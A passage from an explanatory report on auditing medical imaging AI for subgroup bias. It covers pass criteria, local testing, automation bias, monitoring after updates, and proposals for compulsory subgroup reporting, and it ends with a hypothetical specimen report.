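To make the predictive values match, the manufacturer would have to raise group B's threshold until two-thirds of its alerts were correct. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, this would reduce sensitivity in group B from 80% to about 44%.

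The choice of measure can also reverse which group appears worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that, among patients who were ill, the networks were more likely to miss disease in women and young people. But among patients the networks called healthy, women and young people were less likely to be ill than men and older people.

Equal miss rates across patient groups should generally take priority for software that looks for an emergency, because a low rate of illness in a group does not help the patients in it who are sick. A product that recommends a risky procedure might call for the opposite priority.

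### Four pass rules

The auditor and the hospital should agree on what counts as a pass before the test. The audits worked through earlier both measured a gap of 8 points, with miss rates of 10% in group A and 18% in group B. The smaller audit gave a 95% interval for the gap of −0.1 to 16.1 points, and the larger one 5.4 to 10.6. The results depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Smaller audit | Larger audit |
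|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Pass | Fail |
| Gap of at most 5 points | Not shown | Fail |
| At most 25% missed in every group | Not shown | Pass |
| No worse than current care | Needs another study | Needs another study |

**No significant difference** is the worst of these rules. It makes a product more likely to pass when the evidence is thin than when it is good, which gives manufacturers a reason to test as few patients as possible. *CLARiTy* shows how to read results from a small group. Its oldest age band contained only 550 of 25,595 images, and the paper describes the analysis as "not powered for subgroup inference".

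**A maximum gap** rightly requires an audit to prove that the gap is small, if the whole interval has to lie within the limit. Neither audit demonstrates a gap of at most 5 points. The smaller audit's interval includes a gap of 16 points, and the larger audit's interval excludes gaps below 5.4. Even a fairly good product needs a large study to pass. If the true miss rates were 10% and 12%, an audit would need about 1,100 diseased patients from group B and 4,500 from group A for an 80% chance of passing. The rule's weakness is that it ignores the level of performance, so a product that misses 40% of disease in both groups would pass.

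**Requiring a minimum performance for every group** deals with that weakness. If the limit is a 25% miss rate, only the larger audit shows that the product meets it for group B, because the 95% interval runs from 11.7% to 26.7% in the smaller audit and from 15.7% to 20.5% in the larger. But the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a manufacturer that meets it has no reason to close the remaining gap.

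The standard **no worse than current care** comes closest to what patients need to know. It requires a reader study with results for each group and a margin, set in advance, for how much worse the product may perform. Like any comparison with clinicians, it can preserve a bias they already have.

A sensible decision combines three criteria. The product should leave no group worse off than it is now, and its performance in every group should meet a minimum that clinicians and patients consider acceptable. A performance gap between groups that exceeds the agreed maximum should block the sale unless the manufacturer can show what causes the gap and why it cannot reasonably be reduced.

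### When a product helps everyone unequally

That last condition raises an ethical question. Suppose a reader study finds these miss rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Radiologists with the product | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

The product doubles the gap between the groups, but it also finds disease in 60 more of every 1,000 sick patients in group B. This is a strong reason to allow its use, because withholding it to protect group B would leave more disease, such as pneumothorax, undetected in both groups.

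There are also respectable arguments for delaying the product until the gap is fixed. Once the product is selling, its maker has less reason to fix it. A group that has long received worse care may reasonably object to a new technology that leaves it further behind, and may come to trust the hospital less. Delay does little harm if the fix would take a month, but it is much harder to justify if the fix would take years or nobody knows how to do it.

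The argument for release also depends on the product helping everyone. This is plausible for software that gives a radiologist a second opinion, but less so for software that reorders the reading queue, because moving one patient forward moves others back. If the product flags more of the sick patients in group A, the sick patients it misses in group B may wait longer than they would have without it. An auditor of such a product should therefore compare the groups' waiting times as well as their miss rates.

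Equality is harder to justify when it is reached by making one group's results worse. The hospital could close the 8-point gap in the example by ignoring some correct alerts in group A until radiologists missed 18% of sick patients there too. It would then miss 80 more of every 1,000 sick patients in group A and find no more in group B. It is difficult to see what has been gained if no one in group B benefits, and philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Yang and colleagues warn that methods which enforce equal error rates often level down in this way, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that doing so is ethically desirable.

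A loss to the better-served group can sometimes serve a purpose, however. A higher threshold for group A would also reduce its false alarms, and radiologists might spend the time they save on group B's images. A hospital can measure whether they do, and a manufacturer that defends such a trade should have to show how many more patients in group B are found as a result.

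## Checking the product in the hospital and after updates

A product that passes a national audit can still fail at a particular hospital, because the audit measures its average performance at the hospitals that supplied the test data. For example, Epic, an electronic records company, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold used in the study, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA finalised its 2022 guidance on decision-support software after scrutiny of this tool, according to MedTech Dive.

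### Why results change from one hospital to another

Equipment is one reason to check a product in the hospital where it is used. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the text put to the College's Council, advises practices to test a product on images from a variety of machines and protocols. The test images should include low-dose images and images already processed by other AI software, if the practice uses them. A hospital that installs new processing software on its X-ray machines can change the pneumothorax product's performance even if the product itself stays the same.

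The patients also differ. Most of the data used to train medical deep learning systems came from California, New York or Massachusetts, according to a 2020 study cited in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. One hospital may also see milder cases of the same disease than another. Suppose the product misses 5% of large pneumothoraces and 30% of small ones. It will miss 10% of cases at a trauma centre where 80% are large, but 20% at a hospital where 40% are large.

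Prevalence affects how much radiologists trust the alerts. In the earlier example, 31% of alerts were correct at a hospital where 5% of patients had a pneumothorax. If only 1% of patients had one, 8% of alerts would be correct. Radiologists who have to dismiss about 11 false alerts for every correct one may start to dismiss correct alerts too.

A hospital's workflow can create a gap between groups even if the model has no fault. For example, if an outpatient clinic mostly treats women and its images go through a separate system that never passes them to the product, the product cannot help those women.

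### Testing the product locally

A local test has six steps:

1. Request the manufacturer's results for each subgroup, with the number of diseased patients, the threshold and the product version.
2. Write down the groups, the measures and the acceptable limits.
3. Run the product on archived cases, then silently on new ones.
4. Establish which patients had the disease without relying on the product.
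5. Compare the groups with each other and with the manufacturer's results.
6. Decide whether to use the product, set limits for stopping, and name the person who will enforce them.

Hospitals can start with the questions in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to ask how the vendor evaluated bias, for which populations, and whether it will validate or tune the product on a representative local sample. In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego reports that similar information, the 31 "source attributes" that health records companies must disclose, has helped it screen models.

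In a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, clinicians do not see the product's output. Archived cases provide a larger sample, but a silent trial shows whether the product receives the right images and returns results in time.

The silent trial also produces radiologists' reports that the product cannot have influenced. Radiologists should re-read every case in which the product and the report disagree, plus a random sample of the cases in each group in which they agree. Re-reading only the disagreements would not reveal a pneumothorax that both the product and the original report had missed.

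#### Limits for stopping

The hospital should set its stopping rules before anyone has come to depend on the product. For the pneumothorax product, they might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The version, or the score on a stored reference image, changes without notice | Pause immediately |
| The product misses five or more of 20 consecutive confirmed cases in a main group | Pause and re-read recent negative images from that group |
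| The false alarm rate in a group doubles | Investigate within a week |
| Children's images repeatedly reach this adults-only product | Pause it for the affected machines |

The American College of Radiology also asks practices to decide who has the authority to take a product offline. It suggests stopping rules for children that cover worse performance, misrouted examinations and a high rate of overrides by radiologists. It recommends monitoring performance in subgroups but does not suggest equivalent stopping rules for sex or race, so hospitals have to write their own.

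The College recommends a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician and excludes any member who requested a product from the decision on it. This is sensible for purchasing, but a committee that meets once a month is too slow for an emergency, so the radiologist on duty should be able to switch the product off. Staff should already have practised working without it.

### What a small hospital can learn from few cases

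Suppose a small hospital takes chest radiographs of 4,000 patients a year, half of them women, and 1% of patients have a pneumothorax. A year of archives then contains about 20 women with a pneumothorax. If the product misses 10% of cases in women, as the manufacturer promises, the hospital would see five or more misses among those 20 only about 4% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, it would see five or more about 76% of the time, so it has a good chance of catching a gross failure. But if the true rate is 20%, it would see five or more only 37% of the time.

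At these odds, a hospital that applies the stopping rule above to three groups will pause a product that works as promised in about one of every eight rounds of checks. That is acceptable if a pause means a few days of re-reading, but not if it means cancelling the contract.

From about 2,000 women without a pneumothorax, the hospital can measure a false-positive rate of 10% much more precisely, to within about 1.3 percentage points. It can also compare how often the product rejects images from each group, which requires no diagnosis.

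For a group that makes up 8% of patients, the same hospital sees about three cases a year. Collecting the 196 needed to measure sensitivity to within 5 points would take about 60 years, so the hospital has to pool data with others. Each hospital can share counts of detected and missed cases by group, without sharing images, as long as they all use the same version, threshold and reference standard. They should also keep each hospital's counts separate, because a pooled result can hide a fault at one hospital.

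### Whether radiologists correct biased output

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do once they see the output. Experiments suggest that clinicians follow wrong advice fairly often, so the radiologist, whom manufacturers often point to as a safeguard, may not catch the product's errors.

In the most relevant experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest radiographs. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over.

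| Help given | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with image explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary model did good. Explanations highlighting the parts of the radiograph that supposedly drove the prediction did not help significantly, although they should have exposed the bias. The bias was probably stronger than it would be in a real product, and the participants were not radiologists.

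Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced graded 80% and 20% correctly. Hospitals should therefore be especially wary of relying on a junior doctor to catch a product's mistakes at night.

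The way a product presents its output may also affect whether its bias carries over into users' decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Participants showed no racial or religious bias when they decided without advice. Their decisions became biased when a biased model recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. Marking a radiograph might similarly leave more room for judgment than drafting a diagnosis, though this experiment did not involve images.

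None of these experiments tested the most important case here, in which software fails to flag a woman's small pneumothorax. A hospital can investigate this itself by comparing the share of the product's misses that radiologists caught during the silent trial with the share they catch after launch, separately for men and women. If the share falls, the radiologists are probably relying on the software's negative results. Having them record their own reading before they see the output should reduce this reliance, but it takes more time.

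### What to tell patients

The Joint Commission and the Coalition advise hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant", so hospitals largely decide when to do either. The American College of Radiology encourages openness with patients even where the law does not require it. It also warns that a wrong AI result in an online patient portal could cause anxiety or inappropriate action. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a notice on messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed professional reviewed them.

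A general notice to patients is probably enough for software that gives a radiologist a second opinion. It should explain what the software does, that a radiologist makes the diagnosis, and whom to ask for more information. Asking every emergency patient for separate consent would delay care and give them little information. Patients deserve a more direct explanation when software advises them itself or acts without a clinician's review.

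Patients should also be able to find out whether the hospital has tested the product in people like them, and whether it found a difference in performance. Telling them would not make them responsible for the risk, since they cannot check their own radiographs. If a later audit shows that the product missed more disease in one group, the hospital should re-read that group's recent negative images and contact anyone whose disease the product missed, even if it had already told patients that it uses AI.

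### Monitoring after launch

The Joint Commission and the Coalition recommend checking a product more often the closer it is to decisions about patients. They also advise hospitals to use their existing safety committees and to report AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent organisation that can spot patterns across hospitals. Such reporting is particularly useful for detecting bias, which rarely shows in a single case.

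The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes a registry called Assess-AI. A language model extracts diagnoses from the hospital's radiology reports, and the registry compares them with the product's output. The registry covers pneumothorax, collects anonymised patient demographics and lets a hospital compare its results with national figures. It gives small hospitals a practical way to pool data.

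Agreement between the product and radiologists' reports can be misleading once the radiologists see its output. Suppose 100 women have a pneumothorax and the product misses 30. The radiologists confirm all 70 cases it flags but find only some of the 30 it missed.

| | Radiologists read independently | Radiologists rely on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases they find | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
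| Cases in the reports | 94 | 76 |
| Product's apparent miss rate | 26% | 8% |

The product appears to improve as radiologists rely on it more, although it still misses 30 women. If they rely on it less for men, the comparison between the sexes could also be wrong. To avoid this, the hospital should regularly have radiologists re-read a random sample of negative images without seeing the product's output. It should also look for missed cases in CT scans and records of chest drains.

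#### Certification

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The certification covers governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and staff training, but does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is evidence that a hospital has a process for finding bias, but not that the software it uses to detect pneumothorax works as well for women as for men.

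The American College of Radiology runs a similar programme, ARCH-AI, which recognises sites that attest to having such processes, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the College's Council is expected to consider formal accreditation in spring 2027.

### When the underlying model changes

If a product's backbone or language model runs on a vendor's computers, the vendor can replace it overnight without the manufacturer's agreement. An update that improves average performance can still make the product worse for one group, as in this hypothetical test of two versions on the same patients with pneumothorax:

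| | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Men (300) | 30 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Women (100) | 12 (12%) | 20 (20%) |
| All (400) | 42 (10.5%) | 35 (8.8%) |

A manufacturer that looked only at the bottom row would approve the update. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the harm easier to detect. Suppose the new version misses 10 women the old one caught and catches two the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Had they been tested on different women, an increase from 12% to 20% would not have been statistically significant.

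#### Version pinning and repeat benchmarking

The best protection is version pinning, in which the vendor agrees to keep supplying one fixed version of the model, so the manufacturer can test a new version before switching to it. Arnold & Porter note that in a generative product, changes to prompts, guardrails or the way the product retrieves information can also alter its behaviour, so the manufacturer has to keep these fixed too. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the contract should allow enough time to test the replacement.

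The manufacturer should also check that the vendor keeps its promise. Innolitics proposes running a standard test every night and comparing the results. For a pneumothorax score, a few stored images are enough to reveal most changes. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the manufacturer has to compare error rates over many runs. If the nightly test detects a change, the manufacturer has to repeat the full subgroup test to find out whether the product now performs worse for any group.

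#### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that wants to update its product may need a new FDA submission. To avoid one for each foreseeable change, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August of that year, the agency recommends three parts:

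- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain how the plan works. The manufacturer assesses risks, including unintended bias, and must test that an update does not damage performance it was not meant to change. It can also plan an improvement for a defined group of patients, such as retraining the adapter on more radiographs of women. The plan should cover how the manufacturer will monitor changes in subgroup performance and when it will return to the old version. If an update is in the plan and passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. Other updates will usually need one.

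Whether such a plan protects women depends on its pass criteria. The update in the table above would pass if the plan required only that overall sensitivity not fall, but it would fail if the plan required that sensitivity not fall in either sex. Manufacturers should include criteria for each main group, and hospitals should ask to see them. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to flag changes in subgroup performance in notes provided with each version. A hospital should repeat at least a short version of its local test after each update, because the manufacturer's test patients may differ from its own patients.

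A change control plan fits poorly with changes that the vendor makes unannounced. The manufacturer cannot describe in advance a model it knows nothing about, and by the time it detects the change, patients may already have received results from the new version. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Arnold & Porter report that the options range from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation beforehand. A record alone seems too weak for a new backbone in a product used to detect emergencies. If the vendor will not offer a fixed version, the manufacturer should choose another vendor.

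### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some academic medical centres build their own models, often by adapting a foundation model to their patients. The American College of Radiology groups these models with software that the FDA does not regulate. It recommends extra oversight, which may include the hospital's research ethics board and more resources for monitoring.

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposed a separate legal framework for these models, and three experts who spoke to RAPS supported it. According to MedTech Dive, he had earlier complained that health records companies had limited their software's features to avoid costly and uncertain FDA regulation.

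There is a good case for treating models that hospitals build for their own patients differently from commercial ones. A hospital can test its model on the patients it will be used for, and can retrain it quickly if it finds a gap. Full commercial review might cost more than a model for one hospital is worth. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already makes a comparable distinction. It lets hospitals make devices for their own use without review by a notified body if they meet the safety requirements, document the device and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

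The main objection to local development is that nobody outside the hospital is required to ask about bias. The team that built the model may also choose the test patients, judge the results and benefit from the publication. Local development does not remove bias inherited from another organisation's backbone, and the hospital may know no more about the backbone's pretraining data than a manufacturer does. An academic medical centre may run a dozen hospitals with very different patients, so testing the model only at the main campus is not enough.

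A separate framework would be reasonable if it reduced the paperwork but kept the subgroup test, and if someone independent of the developers ran that test. The framework should stop applying once another organisation wants to use the model. The networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained at one hospital often did far worse on images from other hospitals, and a hospital that receives such a model needs evidence as much as one that buys a commercial product.

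## Proposals to make subgroup reporting compulsory

A hospital choosing between commercial products needs each manufacturer's results by patient group, but usually cannot find them in public documents. Several researchers therefore want to make some kind of subgroup reporting a condition of developing or selling medical AI.

### What manufacturers publish now

When the FDA authorises a device, it normally publishes a short summary of the evidence. Several teams have searched these summaries for information about the patients in the tests. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* repeats an early count by the news site STAT. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker,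 Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined many more devices. The newest count, in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), covers a single year.

| Count | Devices examined | Summaries with the information |
|---|---|---|
| STAT | 161, authorised 2012 to 2020 | Sex 8%; race 4% |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, authorised 1995 to 2023 | Age 19.4%; race or ethnicity 3.6% |
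| Windecker and colleagues | 903, authorised up to August 2024; 505 reported a clinical study | Of those 505: sex 28.7%; age 23.2% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168, authorised in 2024 | Sex 43.5%; race or ethnicity 15.5% |

Most of these figures show how often manufacturers described their test patients, not how often they reported results for each group. A summary that gives the number of women in the test counts as reporting sex, even if it omits the miss rate for women. Windecker and colleagues looked for subgroup information in 505 studies, but only 36% of the studies reported sensitivity at all. The share that reported sensitivity separately for men and women is therefore probably well below 28.7%.

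The percentages also depend on what each team counted. Muralidharan and colleagues found some demographic information in 22.1% of summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers much the same period, found it for only 4.5% of devices, and a bias assessment for 8.7%. Reporting seems to have improved by 2024, though from a very low level.

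Published studies also rarely report performance by demographic subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 included the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also included the product's performance in those groups, and only eight included both for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to include subgroup results than older ones. In Japan, none of the approved radiology products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* had published results by age, sex or ethnicity.

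#### What the regulator sees

These reviews do not show that manufacturers failed to run the tests. The FDA's reviewers see the whole submission, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting* warns that the public summaries may omit some of it. Because the FDA asked for subgroup results in its 2025 draft guidance, recent confidential files probably contain more of them than the summaries do. The FDA could easily settle this question by publishing how many submissions included results by sex, age and race, without naming any product.

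For a hospital, an unpublished result is almost as useless as a missing one. An overall figure says surprisingly little about any one group, as Walston and colleagues demonstrate with a simple formula. Let *S* be the overall sensitivity and *x* the group's share of the patients. In the worst case, every patient the product misses belongs to that group, and its sensitivity there is

1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*.

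One chest radiograph product had an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were women, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the worst case is zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or less. Strictly, these calculations should use the group's share of the patients with the disease, which many studies do not report. Products are unlikely to reach the worst case, but a reader who has only the overall figure cannot rule out a sensitivity close to it.

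### The proposals

Glocker and colleagues want comprehensive bias and subgroup performance analysis to become an integral part of developing and auditing foundation models. Their own study supports this. The developers of the CXR foundation model had already used CheXpert to test how well it worked on new data. Glocker's team later found the gaps between subgroups in the same images, so the developers could have found them before any customer used the model.

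They also argue that foundation models need to be fully accessible, so that outsiders can look for bias in the features and try to remove it. Glocker said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* that inspecting a model this way could help to monitor it continuously. The proposal does not specify who would enforce any of this, and manufacturers would still have to test their finished products.

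A second idea is the model card, a short description of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits in a standard format. The FDA's 2025 draft includes an example, and Walston and colleagues favour something similar, in the style of the facts label on packaged food. A standard table makes missing results easier to notice than they would be in free text. If a manufacturer left out the results for women, for example, their row would be empty.

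Model cards are of limited use if people can't find them. Windecker and colleagues found that the FDA's website often gave too little information to judge whether a device would work for other patients, and they note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices. Walston and colleagues had to combine the FDA's list, the EU's general device database and an independent register to work out which products were on sale. Even then, they struggled to find the studies. A public register with an entry for each version of a product, and its model card attached, would solve most of this problem.

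Under all these proposals, the manufacturer or developer produces its own figures. Walston and colleagues suggest that a public-private partnership or a network of outside laboratories could help to evaluate products, and cite a 2024 proposal in *JAMA* by Shah, Halamka and colleagues for a nationwide network of such laboratories. Such a laboratory could test each product on images that no manufacturer has seen.

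### Disclosure through health-record software

The United States already requires disclosure to hospitals but is about to stop doing so. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic record software. Its 2024 rule requires companies that supply predictive tools with certified software to give users the 31 source attributes. According to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, companies had to comply from 31 December 2024.

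The attributes cover the training data, the test results, who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, and how the developer will maintain it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

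In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the source attributes. The final rule, issued in October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still abolished the source attributes and the risk management duty. The disclosure duty therefore ends on 28 December 2026, the effective date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

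According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three main reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The first reason is true but does not address Craige's point about who the disclosures were for. Many commenters opposed the change, and some of them made the same point.

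The third reason is the weakest. Many of the tools that come with record software fall under the exemption for decision support, so the FDA never reviews them. ONC points to the rule against discrimination, but that rule binds hospitals, which could use the source attributes to comply with it. ONC's decision therefore makes compliance harder.

A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its purchase contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking for them again with every update. Large health systems will probably get them, but a hospital with 50 beds has little bargaining power over a national software company, which is a good argument for a general rule.

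### Objections to compulsory reporting

#### Cost to small firms

A fixed reporting cost is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company. HHS estimates that the whole October rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers every criterion ONC removed or revised, so it does not measure the cost of the AI disclosures.

The burden of compulsory reporting depends on what the law requires. A manufacturer that already knows the age and sex of its test patients can break down the results in an afternoon. Finding several hundred more patients from a small minority could take a year and cost more than the company has. A reasonable rule would require every manufacturer to break down results using the data it already holds, and to find more patients only where the risk justifies it. Lack of money may not be the main obstacle to reporting. Walston and colleagues found that manufacturer-funded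 studies were no more likely than others to report subgroup results, although they had too few funded studies to rule out a fairly large difference.

#### Groups that are too small

Many test sets cannot support a useful estimate for each group. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software and calculated that 14 were too small to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in both men and women. One dataset had 1,232 patients, a tenth of whom had tuberculosis, but would have needed about 2,800.

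Results for small groups are worth reporting even when their intervals are wide, because they can be pooled. Suppose five hospitals each test the same version of a product on 20 patients from a group who have the target condition, and it detects the condition in 16 at each hospital. Each hospital's 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%, which is nearly useless. Pooling the results gives 80 of 100 and narrows the interval to about 71% to 87%, but this is possible only if the hospitals report groups as small as 20.

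#### Patient privacy

If a report shows that one patient from a small ethnic group had a rare disease at a named hospital, a neighbour might recognise the person. Patients may also decline to give their race, and Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to press them. They suggest labelling the race of these patients as unknown and testing the product on a second, public dataset that records race.

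Most reports need only totals, which reveal little about anyone. Small counts need more care, because readers can work out a single hidden count from the total and the other counts. If a table gives 200 patients in total, 130 in one group and 64 in another, the hidden third group has six. The manufacturer can merge the smallest groups in the public version and send the separate figures to the regulator.

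#### Trade secrets

Publishing a model's error rates by sex may embarrass the company, but it does not reveal how the company built the model, so the rates are not a trade secret. The trade secrecy objection is stronger for pretraining data, because a competitor could learn something from a list of the hospitals that supplied images. Without naming a hospital, the developer could still disclose, for example, that 10% of the patients in the data were women.

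Glocker and colleagues call for full access, which is much harder to reconcile with commercial secrecy because a company that publishes its model gives away most of what it sells. Open models also make some privacy attacks easier. A compromise would let independent researchers examine the model under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they may publish any gap they find.

#### Selective choice of groups

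A manufacturer that chooses its own patient groups can hide a performance gap without lying. Suppose a product misses 12 of 40 sick patients under 40 (30%) and 16 of 160 aged 40 to 64 (10%). If the manufacturer reports a single group of patients under 65, the miss rate is 14%. In the Japanese review, manufacturers of three products published results by make of scanner, but none did so by age or sex.

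A compulsory list of groups with fixed age bands would prevent most of this, especially if manufacturers also had to register any further groups before the test and name those they did not test. Walston and colleagues add that people's expectations are a poor guide to which groups matter, because a model may not learn the same biases as a person.

#### Political opposition

Some people object in principle to governments making companies sort patients by race. Others support the aim but worry about how officials or insurers might use the figures. In the United States, the current administration has told agencies to give low priority to unintended disparities. When ONC proposed to drop the source attributes, it cited the White House's deregulatory approach to AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But ONC's stated reasons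 were burden and usefulness, so it would be unfair to treat the proposal as an attack on demographic reporting.

Measuring a product's results by race does not require anyone to treat patients differently. People who believe medicine should be colour-blind have a particular reason to want to know whether software performs differently by race. Still, a law that depends entirely on racial categories may not survive a change of government, and many countries restrict the collection of such data. Sex, age, site and equipment are much less controversial. A rule that required reporting by these categories everywhere, and by race where hospitals lawfully record it, would reveal many performance gaps even if the part on race were later repealed.

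#### Delay to useful products

If a product helps patients, each month of delay harms some of them. Defenders of stricter rules might answer that authorising devices quickly carries risks too. Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, and 7.8% of those whose summaries stated that there was no study. But many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI, because two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with a physical machine, although such devices made up only about a quarter of the total.

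Compulsory subgroup reporting need not cause much delay, because a manufacturer can break down its existing test results by subgroup while the regulator reviews the rest of its submission. Delays are longer if the manufacturer has to recruit more patients or close a performance gap between subgroups. Whether it has to do so depends on whether the law sets a minimum standard.

### A specimen report

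The following report is for an invented product, and all its figures are hypothetical. It would fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Specimen CXR, version 2.1, at its only threshold (0.50), which the manufacturer fixed before the test |
| Intended use | Flags suspected pneumothorax on adults' frontal chest radiographs in emergency departments, for a radiologist to confirm |
| Test data | 6,000 patients from 14 US hospitals, one radiograph each, taken in 2025; deliberately includes extra patients with pneumothorax; excludes images with a chest drain |
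| Reference standard | CT on the same day where available; otherwise two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Not tested | Children (outside the intended use); patients with rare lung diseases; results by insurance, which most of the hospitals did not supply |
| Too few to report separately | American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients (fewer than 10 with pneumothorax) |
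| Backbone | Third-party model, version 4, frozen; the supplier has promised 12 months' notice of any change |
| Pretraining data: known | About 800,000 chest radiographs from two countries; a program took the labels from radiologists' reports |
| Pretraining data: unknown | Patients' sex, age and race; names of hospitals. The supplier states that none of the 14 test hospitals contributed, but the manufacturer could not verify this |

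| Group | Pneumothoraces missed | False-negative rate (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 79 of 600 | 13.2% (10.7 to 16.1) | 486 of 5,400 (9.0%) |
| Men | 36 of 360 | 10.0% (7.3 to 13.5) | 270 of 2,700 (10.0%) |
| Women | 43 of 240 | 17.9% (13.6 to 23.3) | 216 of 2,700 (8.0%) |
| Aged 18 to 39 | 32 of 180 | 17.8% (12.9 to 24.0) | 98 of 1,400 (7.0%) |
| Aged 40 to 64 | 26 of 220 | 11.8% (8.2 to 16.8) | 180 of 2,000 (9.0%) |
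| Aged 65 and over | 21 of 200 | 10.5% (7.0 to 15.5) | 208 of 2,000 (10.4%) |
| White | 46 of 380 | 12.1% (9.2 to 15.8) | 304 of 3,300 (9.2%) |
| Black | 15 of 90 | 16.7% (10.4 to 25.7) | 70 of 850 (8.2%) |
| Hispanic | 9 of 64 | 14.1% (7.6 to 24.6) | 54 of 620 (8.7%) |
| Asian | 4 of 28 | 14.3% (5.7 to 31.5) | 25 of 290 (8.6%) |
| Other group or not recorded | 5 of 38 | 13.2% (5.8 to 27.3) | 33 of 340 (9.7%) |
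| Fixed X-ray machine | 33 of 330 | 10.0% (7.2 to 13.7) | 288 of 3,600 (8.0%) |
| Portable X-ray machine | 46 of 270 | 17.0% (13.0 to 22.0) | 198 of 1,800 (11.0%) |
| Small pneumothorax | 61 of 250 | 24.4% (19.5 to 30.1) | – |
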